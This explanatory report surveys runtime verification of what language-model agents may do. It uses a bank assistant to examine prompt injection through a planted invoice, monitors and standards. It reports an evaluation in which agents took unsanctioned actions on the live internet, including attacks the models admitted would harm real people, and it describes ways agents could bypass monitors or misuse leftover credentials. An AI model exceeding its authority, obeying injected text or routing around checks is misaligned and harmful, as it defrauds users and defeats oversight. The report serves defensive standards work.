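# Formal runtime verification of what language model agents are permitted to do

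## What does it mean to check an agent's actions at run time?

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it choose and carry out actions, such as sending mail, moving money or running code, to complete a task. Runtime verification, a technique older than today's language models, checks a running system against rules written in a formal language, in which every statement has a single exact meaning. To verify an agent this way, a program compares what the agent does with a precise statement of what it may do, ideally before each action takes effect. Anyone who gives an agent access to real accounts needs to know whether the risk frameworks and standards for AI contain a concrete method for making this comparison, and what a mathematical proof that the agent stays inside its permissions would require.

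### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of functions, and the model can then request a function by writing its name and the values to pass to it in a fixed format. This request is called a tool call. A program around the model, called the harness, reads the request from the model's output, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then writes either another call or an answer to the user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes tasks that take up to 18 different calls.

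A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in a session. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of checker that reads only the trace. Such a checker does not observe or constrain the model's internal reasoning.

Suppose a bank assistant has three tools: read_inbox returns the user's emails, get_transactions returns past payments and their recipients, and send_money(payee, amount) makes a transfer. The user asks the assistant to pay the plumber. The model calls read_inbox and finds an invoice for 180, calls get_transactions to find the account the user paid last time, and then writes a send_money call. Nothing outside the session has changed yet. The harness has received the call but has not run it, so a check at this point can still prevent the payment.

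### What an agent can do and what it may do

Nothing in this arrangement limits the assistant to actions the user wants. The send_money function accepts any payee and any amount that the balance covers. Developers cannot foresee each task, so they choose tools for a whole line of work, and these tools nearly always allow more than the task requires. A policy is one or more written rules that specify which tool calls the agent may make and under what conditions. The actions that the policy allows form the agent's execution boundary, which is usually much smaller than the set of actions the agent could technically perform.

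An attacker can exploit the difference by prompt injection, which means steering the agent towards actions its user did not ask for by planting text in material the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. A line in the plumber's email that gives "new bank details" therefore reaches the model through the same channel as the user's request.

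An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In a cyber security evaluation in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the most serious attempts failed and investigators found no resulting real-world harm. No agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment around the test; AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

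Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent used access it already had to go far beyond its task. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. A stronger sandbox helps against containment failures but would have done little here. The AISI case doesn't show how often authority failures happen in ordinary use. The test conditions were unusually permissive, 17 of the 19 actions came from one model (Anthropic's Mythos 5), and AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

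### Three rules for the bank assistant

Suppose the bank writes down three rules.

- **R1.** No transfer above 500 without the user's confirmation.
- **R2.** Pay only payees that an earlier account lookup returned.
- **R3.** Text from an email must not determine the payee.

Each of the three rules requires more information to check than the one before. For R1, the checker needs only the pending call, because the amount is one of the call's arguments. If the amount is above 500, the checker holds the call and asks the user directly, so it never has to search the conversation for a "yes". For R2, the checker also has to remember what earlier lookups returned, because a send_money call contains an account number but doesn't show whether that number ever appeared in a result of get_transactions. R3 depends on provenance, the record of where a value came from, which an ordinary trace does not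 contain. The model read all its inputs as one stream of text and produced a payee, and the trace does not show which input determined that payee.

An attack on the plumber's invoice shows why the bank might want all three. Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to pay 180 to an account the user has never dealt with. R1 allows the call because the sum is small, but R2 blocks it. If the attacker is instead someone the user once paid for a second-hand bicycle, the account appears in the lookup, so R2 also allows the call and only R3 blocks it. Kekatos and colleagues observe more generally that harmful sequences are rarely visible in any single call, and that a transfer may be dangerous only because of where its payee came from.

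R3 also gets in the way of honest work. One of the banking tasks in AgentDojo is simply to pay a bill stored in a file, and people will want to hand over emailed bills in the same way. Under these rules the assistant can pay the plumber if the user names him and the lookup supplies the account. It cannot pay a new plumber's first invoice, however genuine. A bank might accept that, or add an exception for payees that the user types in, but somebody has to decide, and no technique for checking rules makes the decision for them. (Each of the three rules needs its own formal treatment, which comes later.)

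### Prompts, classifiers, access rights and monitors

People use "guardrail" for several mechanisms that have little in common, and much confusion about agent security comes from treating one as a substitute for another.

The easiest method is to write R1 to R3 as instructions in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation starts. Models often comply, but nothing compels them to, and a model may cross a limit even if it can state that limit correctly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model from the AISI incident into simulated replications of the evaluation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a model's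 own account of its limits as a check on its actions, though it comes from simulations of one rather special kind of task.

A classifier is a separate model that classifies text, for instance by whether it contains an injected instruction or asks for help with a cyberattack. It is useful against content that looks bad, but a request to send 180 to a given account looks the same whether the payee is a plumber or a thief. Its output is also a statistical judgement, so there is no exact definition of what it will catch.

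Access rights, by contrast, are enforced by the bank's servers, which recognise the assistant by its credentials and grant it certain operations, such as reading the inbox or making transfers. These are hard limits, and they are worth narrowing. An assistant that only answers questions about balances should not have send_money at all. But the right to make transfers covers the payment to the thief as well as the payment to the plumber. Bhushan points out that an access token represents authority for some scope and does not prove that a particular tool call matches what the human delegated.

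A runtime monitor reads the trace and the pending tool call and checks whether the policy allows that call. Its verdict follows from the rules and the recorded facts, so the same trace and call always give the same verdict. This makes it possible to prove things about the monitor, but it also means that errors in the rules or records can make the verdict wrong.

None of these four constrained the agents during the AISI evaluation. AISI had not instructed them to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had granted the agents internet access. It had no monitor built for the evaluation running at the time, so its security team noticed the activity only afterwards, through general monitoring of network traffic. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October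 2026, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, it had introduced real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls and was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

### Verification, enforcement and proof

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) divide the field into three separate jobs. Specification is writing a rule down, verification is checking whether an agent follows it, and enforcement is acting when the agent does not. They note that verification can take place before, during or after execution.

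Runtime verification in the strict sense covers only the middle job, which is to check a running system's trace against a formal specification, without necessarily intervening. A bank that runs R2 over yesterday's logs to find suspect transfers is doing this offline. Kekatos and colleagues also work offline, replaying recorded sessions through a monitor without running an agent. Such a replay can show that a rule would have raised an alarm at a certain call, but not what the agent would have done next if someone had blocked the call.

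Runtime enforcement adds the power to block, change or delay an action before it takes effect. For send_money this is the most important part, because the bank may never recover a completed transfer. If σ is the trace so far, a is the pending call, and P is the set of traces the policy permits, then the monitor allows the call exactly when σ·a, the trace with the call added at the end, belongs to P. For R1 the answer depends only on a, and for R2 it depends on the whole of σ. For R3, σ may not contain the facts needed to decide.

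Static verification proves, before anything runs, that a policy or program has some property for all possible inputs. Nobody can do this for the text that a large language model will produce, and agents make up their plans as they go. The policy is much easier to verify. Suppose the bank later adds an exception to R1 for "trusted payees". A static check could prove that no combination of the rules now allows an unconfirmed transfer of 600, or find a counterexample. Static verification could also prove that the monitor's code gives the verdict the rules require on every trace.

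The two methods complement each other. If the monitor is provably correct and every action passes through it, the agent cannot break the rule, whatever text the model produces. The proof concerns the monitor and its surroundings, so the model can remain a black box. Current practice falls well short of this. Dantas and colleagues judge runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they say its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

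### The reference monitor

The idea of putting all the trust in one small checking component is more than fifty years old. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and commissioned a study of how to do it safely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) and his panel took most seriously the danger of a malicious user who could write and run programs to attack the operating system. The usual remedy was to clear everybody to the highest level, which removed the threat by definition but was expensive. The panel wanted a technical defence that would hold whatever program a user ran. The bank has much the same problem, with a language model's output in place of the user's program.

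The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and data and checks each access against a table of what the policy authorises. It has to meet three conditions:

- It runs on every access, with no way round it. For agents the corresponding term is complete mediation: every action with an outside effect passes through the monitor.
- Nobody whom it controls can tamper with it.
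- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

All three conditions are easy to violate with an agent. If the bank assistant can also run code that reaches the bank's servers, it can make a transfer without calling send_money, and a monitor on send_money will not detect it. If the agent can write to the file that contains R1, it can change 500 to 50,000. A second language model used as the monitor may give good verdicts on average, but it does not meet the size condition because nobody can analyse it completely.

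The panel insisted on analysis because it had little faith in testing. "Tiger teams" of friendly attackers had broken into every system they had tried, and Anderson noted that even if such a team failed, the system's security would remain unknown. The second volume goes further and says that where users with different clearances program a shared machine, it is necessary to prove that the system withstands attack. The panel also doubted that anyone could make a system secure by adding protection after it was built, a concern that applies to monitors now being attached to existing harnesses. Later security standards made the reference monitor a formal requirement.

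### AgentDojo and τ-bench

Much of the measured evidence on agents and rules comes from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests an agent in simulated office, chat, travel and banking applications, where some of the data returned by the agent's tools contains an attacker's instructions. The first version combined 97 user tasks with a range of attacker goals to make 629 security cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900. After each run, short deterministic programs inspect the applications to check whether the agent completed the user's task or achieved the attacker's goal.

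The other benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has no attacker. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must serve the customer through database tools while following a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms setting in which the customer can also call tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

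In τ-bench, the tools enforce some of the policy's rules, and the agent is only instructed to follow the others. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the baggage allowances exist only as text, and the agent enters the number of bags to charge for based on its own reading of the rules.

Both benchmarks judge a run mainly by its final state, so they are not very precise tests of rules about single calls. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can return an order without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of the policy, and still pass τ-bench. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) therefore goes too far in stating that an agent that violates any of τ-bench's rules gets no credit. R1 is the same kind of rule as the confirmation requirement, so a good τ-bench score is weak evidence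 that an agent would follow it.

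## Do today's frameworks and standards say how to make the check?

None of the established AI frameworks, laws and standards contains a complete method for deciding whether an agent may make a particular tool call. Most require an organisation to limit what its agents can do but let it choose how. A few technical documents from industry include a check before each call but don't specify how to write the rules.

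Suppose two engineers who never speak to each other each build a monitor for the bank assistant from the same document. If the document contains a method, the two monitors will give the same verdict on every trace. For that to happen, the document has to settle four things:

- Where the check sits. A check in the harness misses a transfer that the agent makes by another route. A check in the bank's servers sees every transfer but not the emails that the agent read beforehand.
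- In what language people write the policy, and what each statement means. R1 forbids a transfer above 500 without confirmation, but it leaves open whether two transfers of 300 to the same payee, a minute apart, need one.
- How the monitor computes its decision from the trace and the pending call, including what it does when the record of an account lookup is missing.
- How somebody outside the bank can test or prove that the monitor conforms.

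### The documents

Much of the official material comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for private companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, AI RMF 1.0 (2023), divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the same four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments to use in place of "AI", so the new name implies no change in the systems covered.

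Other NIST work comes closer to addressing the tool call. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper on how an organisation recognises an agent and grants it access. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*.

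Outside the United States, the EU AI Act (2024) is binding law. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance specifically about agents.

The industry documents are more technical. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), which ranks risks, and an *AI Security Verification Standard*, which lists requirements for testers to check. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (AARM; Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that authorise agents' actions.

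Three protocols handle permissions in practice. OAuth 2.0 (2012) lets a program act on a person's account without the person's password, and a 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the program request more detailed permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools. The Authorization API (AuthZEN), from the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, lets a program query a separate service about whether to allow an action.

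In the table, "open" means that the document leaves the matter to whoever applies it.

| Document | Where the check sits | Policy language and its meaning | How the decision follows | How to test conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Open | Open | Open | The organisation assesses itself |
| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | Open | Open | Open | The organisation compares itself with listed outcomes |
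| NIST, overlays for agents | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| NIST, concept paper on agent identity | Asks for views | Asks for views | Asks for views | Asks for views |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, key practices | A gateway for network traffic; otherwise open | A list of permitted network destinations; otherwise open | Look-up in the list; otherwise open | Attack tests with no pass mark |
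| EU AI Act | Open | Open | Open | Conformity assessment, with detail left to harmonised standards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Open | Open | Open | Audit of the management system |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Human approval before sensitive actions | Open | A person decides | Advice on testing, no pass mark |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Before the call runs | Open | Open | None |
| OWASP verification standard | At run time, before the action | Open | Block on violation; otherwise open | A tester verifies each requirement |
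| Errico's AARM | Before the call runs | Classes of action, no fixed language | Policy plus session context; the test of intent is open | Minimum conformance requirements |
| OAuth with Rich Authorization Requests | The server that receives the call | Structured fields whose meaning each service defines | The server compares the call with the permission | Tests of the protocol, none of the policy |
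| AuthZEN | A separate decision service | Open | Yes or no in a fixed format; the reasoning is open | Tests of the protocol, none of the policy |
| MCP | The tool's server, and the user where the client asks | Open | Open | Tests of the protocol, none of the policy |

The policy language column has the fewest entries. Several documents assume that a policy exists, and some call for its enforcement, but none gives a general language in which the bank could write R1 to R3 so that each has one exact meaning.

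### Requirements that name an outcome

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), which the Cyber AI Profile is based on, lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. The outcome nearest to an execution boundary, PR.AA-05, is that access permissions are "defined in a policy, managed, enforced, and reviewed" and follow least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs.

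Two banks could both report having achieved PR.AA-05, one by putting the three rules in the system prompt, reviewing them every quarter and treating the model's usual compliance as enforcement, and the other by using a monitor that blocks forbidden calls. Most security engineers would accept only the second, and the word "enforced" in the outcome supports their view. But the outcome includes no test that an assessor could use to tell the two apart. Megas and colleagues leave this open intentionally and describe their recommendations as "technology-neutral". Their profile is also an early draft, on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026.

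AI RMF 1.0 is even more general. It calls for organisations to monitor AI systems in production and to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. A bank would be following this guidance even if it switched the assistant off only the morning after the assistant had paid a thief.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation more than to the software. An auditor checks that the company has a process for identifying AI risks, choosing controls and keeping records, and can then certify the company. Two certified banks may have different rules about payees, or none, as long as each followed its own process to decide.

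The EU AI Act has the force of law, but its detailed duties apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not carrying out a customer's payments, so the bank assistant may well fall outside it. For high-risk systems, the Act requires "automatic recording of events", which would give a monitor part of the trace it needs. It also requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A stop button halts the whole system once a person has noticed something wrong, whereas a monitor has to stop one call and let the next one through.

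The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. These standards could in principle describe how to check a tool call. The Commission's original request listed ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not the authorisation of individual actions. A working group could still cover that under cybersecurity or human oversight.

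NIST's control overlays have a better chance of becoming specific. The SP 800-53 catalogue contains security controls, some with blanks for an organisation to fill in. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* (COSAiS was the project's earlier name) explains that an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular technology and set the values in the blanks. The catalogue includes a reference monitor control, AC-25, which an overlay for agents that move money could select. Progress has been slow. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025, but by 20 October 2026 the only overlay text available was an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), and the two agent overlays were still "proposed use cases".

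### The October 2026 key practices

The ten voluntary key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closer to addressing runtime enforcement than any other official document. The three agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

Item 1.5 calls for limits on an agent's network access through "a strict allowlist where possible", with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and everything else is forbidden. For this one kind of action, the item gives nearly a whole method, so two engineers working from it would build much the same check. The list is the policy, and the gateway looks up each destination in it. A tester can try a destination that is not on the list and see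 whether the connection fails.

A strict allowlist would probably have prevented most of the unsanctioned actions in the AISI evaluation. It would not help the bank's customer, because the payments to the plumber and the thief both go to the bank's own payment server, which has to be on the list. R2 is in effect an allowlist of payees, built up during the session, but item 1.5 covers only network access.

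Item 1.1 applies least privilege to information, systems and tools, limiting each agent "to what is necessary to perform intended tasks". An assistant whose job includes payments keeps the send_money tool, so it can still pay anyone.

Item 1.6 has the most promising wording. It calls for a control policy that sets out "intended responses to defined scenarios and infrastructure for automated enforcement". Because the document is about incidents, the more natural reading is a response plan, under which software isolates or shuts down an agent once something has gone wrong. Item 1.7 supports this reading, because it calls for ways to block or terminate an agent's activity when the organisation detects an incident or near-miss, by which time a transfer may have gone through. Read generously, item 1.6 also covers a monitor that blocks a send_money call to an unknown payee. A bank could therefore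 satisfy item 1.6 with or without a check before each call.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" of its operator. Including implicit policies makes sense for people who investigate afterwards. AISI had never told its agents to leave real people alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that they had broken no policy. A monitor, however, can only apply rules that somebody has written down, so it cannot enforce everything the definition covers.

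In another respect, the definition covers less than the bank needs. The agencies explain in a footnote that actions resulting from a prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary directed them, and that they do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. If the planted text in the plumber's email leads the assistant to pay a thief, that is outside the definition, although the bank would have R3 for this case. The agencies want to separate agents that go wrong by themselves from agents that have been attacked. They also note that a control incident can consist of unauthorised financial transactions, but if an organisation copied the definition into its monitoring rules, those rules would not cover prompt injection, the most obvious attack on a bank assistant.

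In item 1.9, the agencies tell organisations to test and attack their control measures before deployment, using both people and AI systems. They set no pass mark, so Anderson's objection to relying on failed attacks applies here too. In item 1.8, they tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A separate practice covers validating and securing the monitors themselves, which resembles the reference monitor's condition that nobody under its control can tamper with it.

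### Who may call a tool, and whether this call is right

Most current standards work on agents concerns identity and authorisation, meaning which agent is asking, on whose behalf, and what access it has. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* says that people commonly hand their own passwords to agents, which leaves the service unable to tell the agent from its user. It adds that developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them, and often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the person or system that operates it.

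Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments that NIST received on agent security. A large group of respondents, including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson, want agents to have distinct and verifiable identities. Some of these companies sell identity products, so their support is weak evidence that identity is the main problem. Respondents also reject "the model will refuse" as a security control.

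Good credentials help achieve complete mediation. If the assistant's key to the payment server is left in a log file, whoever finds it can make transfers directly, bypassing a monitor in the harness. NIST warns that an agent may itself find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work only for their rightful holder prevent some of this misuse.

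Ordinary OAuth grants broad access rights. The user approves the assistant's access, an authorisation server issues a token, and the assistant presents the token with each request to the payment server. The token carries scopes, short text labels such as "payments" whose meaning the authorisation server decides. The payment server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the operation, so a payment to the thief passes just as one to the plumber does.

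Rich Authorization Requests go a good deal further. Instead of a label, the permission can contain a structured description of one payment, with its amount and the payee's account. In the bank's case the sequence would be:

1. The harness asks for permission to pay 180 to a given account.
2. The authorisation server shows these details to the user, who approves them.
3. The server issues a token that contains the details.
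4. The payment server accepts only a transfer that matches them.

This enforces R1 and more, since the user now confirms every payment, even small ones. A permission this narrow also limits what the agent does with it, because it allows only one action, contrary to a reader's comment under NIST's post that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". The weak point is now the first step. If the model took the account number from the planted text, the harness requests permission to pay the thief. The user sees the expected amount next to an unfamiliar string of digits and may well approve. The extension has no standard way to require that the payee come from an earlier lookup, or to forbid taking it from an email. A bank can program its authorisation server to refuse such requests, but it would be writing its own policy in its own code.

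People who face constant permission requests learn to click "allow" without reading, a problem NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares it with attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one. The 2025 versions of the MCP specification nevertheless recommend that a human always be able to deny a tool call. They make authorisation optional and base it on OAuth where a server uses it. NIST mentions pre-approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to ask users fewer questions. An approved plan could also serve as a policy for a single session, if somebody defined its format and what counts as a departure from it.

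AuthZEN standardises the request and response for a runtime check. Before an action, one component sends a request to a decision service and receives a yes or no. The request specifies a subject (the assistant, acting for this user), an action (send_money), a resource (the account) and a context, which might include the amount. A bank can then replace its decision service without rewriting the harness. But AuthZEN does not specify the rules or reasoning inside the service. To apply R2, the service would need the accounts that earlier lookups returned. The harness could send them as context, but there is no general requirement to do so.

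Another commenter on NIST's post said the same gap arises over time, because after an organisation grants authorisation, the agent changes tools, passes work to another agent or finds a different path to its goal. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification under development, which would carry the authorisation context along such a chain of calls and help ensure that each delegation narrows what the next agent may do. This addresses delegation but does not record where a payee's account number came from.

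NIST has not yet decided what to build on these foundations. In its February 2026 concept paper, it asks, for example, how AI agents differ from other software agents and what standards exist or are emerging for managing their access. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Booth (2026) continued the blog series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments, which the agency is using to decide the scope and whether to build a demonstration at all.

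Two details suggest that the project could cover the policy language. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the concept paper, lists Next Generation Access Control among the standards under consideration. This standard represents a policy as a graph of users, resources and their attributes, and derives each decision from paths through the graph, so a policy has an exact meaning and a defined way to compute its decisions. SpruceID, an identity software company, asked NIST in its comments for "formally verifiable policy languages", so that organisations can analyse everything an agent's permissions allow. It names Cedar, a language for access rules, and WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that would need a different kind of analysis.

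### Checks in front of the call

OWASP and Errico start with the tool call. OWASP's agentic Top 10 recommends several defences against tool misuse, including a policy enforcement point that examines a call's intent and arguments before the call runs. The verification standard turns similar advice into requirements. A tester must verify that runtime policies restrict which tools an agent may invoke and which values it may supply, and that the system blocks violations.

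This requirement improves on PR.AA-05. A tester could ask the bank assistant to send 600 without confirmation and see what happens, and the bank with only a system prompt would have no evidence to show except the model's good behaviour. But the requirement doesn't determine what the rules should be, so a bank whose policy limits transfers to 500,000 would pass because it restricts the values an agent may supply.

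Errico's AARM is the most complete of these documents. A conforming system intercepts each action before it takes effect, accumulates context over the session, evaluates the action, enforces the verdict and writes a tamper-evident record. The specification separates actions that are always forbidden from actions whose permission depends on context, as R2 and R3 require. AARM also describes several places to intercept actions, such as a gateway between agent and tools or a layer in the operating system, and treats them as deserving different degrees of trust. A gateway intercepts only the calls that pass through it. A layer in the operating system can catch an agent that opens its own connection, but it may be hard to tell at that level that the connection is a payment.

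AARM's evaluation step is not fully formal. A conforming system has to check each action against policy and also judge whether the action is aligned with the user's intent. Nobody has a general formal definition of intent, and the obvious way to implement the judgement is to ask another language model. Two conforming products could then disagree about the same payment, and nobody could prove either right. A bank could still combine exact rules with the parts of AARM that cover interception and records, since those parts don't depend on the test of intent. AARM is also only one proposal and not an official standard.

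Singapore's framework relies more on people. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data that an agent can reach and to require human approval before sensitive or irreversible actions, such as payments. R1 is a rule of this kind. The framework leaves each organisation to set the thresholds and to write any rules that do not call for human approval.

### Should a standard prescribe the method?

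Outcome-based frameworks leave methods open for good reason, because technology changes faster than standards do. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep reshaping how organisations carry out their practices. If a framework had prescribed classifiers as the defence for agents in 2023, banks might now be paying for a control that cannot distinguish a plumber's account from a thief's.

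Agents also differ in what they are used for. A rule about payments can refer directly to the amount and the payee. A coding agent's command to an operating system is a line of text that may start a dozen other programs, and a policy language designed for payments would have few terms for describing it. Attacks on agents are also still changing, and defences are hard to prescribe while experts are still agreeing on what to call the attacks. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, with a focus on agents. The agency wants it to give later standards a common vocabulary.

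Organisations might also satisfy a prescribed method but miss its purpose. For example, a bank could write valid formal rules that permit almost everything, prove that its monitor enforces them, and receive a certificate.

But a requirement nobody can test gives no assurance. When a bank reports that it enforces least privilege, customers learn something only if a bank could fail the requirement. Under PR.AA-05, a bank that relies on a prompt and a bank that has a monitor can both make that report in good faith, and the difference becomes visible after a loss. Vague requirements also do little for the bank that paid for a monitor, because it cannot show that it has met a higher standard than its competitor.

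Arguably, general frameworks should leave the detail to sector regulators. Banking is a good test of this because its supervisors are experienced and a payment is easy to describe exactly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for examining how banks use AI, including for payments. The framework (OCC, 2026) has sections on permitted use, testing and the risk tiers of agents. But it labels both its controls and its method for assigning risk tiers "illustrative", so a bank cannot treat them as a fixed specification. The OCC may supply the detail later when it examines individual banks, though other banks would not necessarily see it.

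A standard could partly reconcile the two positions by specifying the evidence a bank must produce and leaving the method open. It could require the bank to publish the meaning of its policy language, but let the bank choose the language. It could also require the bank to log the policy version, the facts the monitor used and the verdict for every call, in enough detail for an assessor to recompute the verdict independently. The standard could include sample sessions with known correct answers, such as a transfer of 600 without confirmation, or a transfer to an account that no lookup returned. The OpenID Foundation already does something similar for identity protocols, certifying products against automated tests without prescribing their code.

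Such requirements would expose the bank that relies on a system prompt, because a prompt produces no verdicts to recompute. Other banks could still use a graph, a logic or an ordinary program. The requirements would not prevent weak rules, so an assessor would still have to read the policy and judge whether a limit of 500,000 makes sense. Recomputing verdicts also would not reveal a transfer that bypassed the monitor, because the monitor's log would have no entry for it. For payments, at least, an assessor could check an independent record, the bank's own ledger, for transfers by the assistant that have no matching verdict.

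## Have other security and safety standards asked for proof or runtime monitors?

Several older standards contain requirements specific enough for a product to fail them. The strictest ones in computer security require a mathematical proof about the component that enforces the rules. An aircraft standard instead accepts a runtime monitor as a substitute for evidence that complicated software is correct.

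### The Orange Book

In the 1980s the US government made Anderson's reference monitor a basis for grading commercial products. The criteria the Department of Defense (1985) adopted, called the Orange Book after their cover, sort operating systems into seven classes, from D (minimal protection) to A1 (verified design). The department had to use them when evaluating the security of systems for classified information.

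Unlike the AI frameworks, the Orange Book contains an exact access rule. From class B1 upwards, every covered program and file carries a label with a classification level ℓ and a set of categories C, such as project names. A program p may read a file f only if ℓ(p) ≥ ℓ(f) and C(p) ⊇ C(f). It may write to f only if ℓ(p) ≤ ℓ(f) and C(p) ⊆ C(f). A program running at "secret" can therefore read an unclassified file but cannot copy secrets into it, even if the program is malicious.

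To reach A1, a vendor had to do five things:

1. Write a formal model of the security policy, and prove that it is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
2. Write a formal specification of what each function of the trusted computing base does. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that enforces the policy.
3. Show that the specification is consistent with the model, by proof where tools existed and by informal argument elsewhere.
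4. Show informally that the real code and hardware match the specification.
5. Search by formal analysis for covert channels, and justify any that remain. A covert channel is an indirect signal, as when a secret program changes the amount of free disk space and an unclassified one reads it.

The proof covers the design but not the code. Drafts of the criteria had a further class, A2, for verified code. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, says in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question* that the drafters dropped A2 because it was beyond the state of the art.

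A team of government evaluators at the National Computer Security Center then studied the product's design, source code and object code and tried to break in. To pass, the product could have no design flaws and only a few correctable implementation flaws, and there had to be reasonable confidence that few remained. The October 2026 key practices for agents have no pass mark. The center also evaluated the proof tools. An A1 system also needed a kind of runtime monitor, which watched for a build-up of events that might indicate an imminent violation, alerted the administrator and, if the events continued, took the least disruptive action to end them.

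Few products reached A1. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, four of them at A1.

Although the rule was exact, people disagreed about what it applied to. For instance, vendors and evaluators argued over whether the channels programs use to exchange messages were "named objects" and so needed access controls. Lipner reports that an online forum about the meaning of the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. A bank would have the same trouble with R1, the rule that transfers above 500 need confirmation, when deciding whether a standing order counts as a transfer.

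The Orange Book's method suits an agent monitor better than its policy does. The access rule protects secrets, and Schaefer points out that A1's formal assurances do not confine information among programs and files with the same label. The customer's emails, past payments and account would probably all have the same label, so the rule would not stop the assistant from paying a thief whose account number appears in an email.

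### The Common Criteria

At the end of the 1990s the international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. By Lipner's count, 17 countries were running evaluations in 2015 and nine more accepted the results. The Common Criteria define seven assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested").

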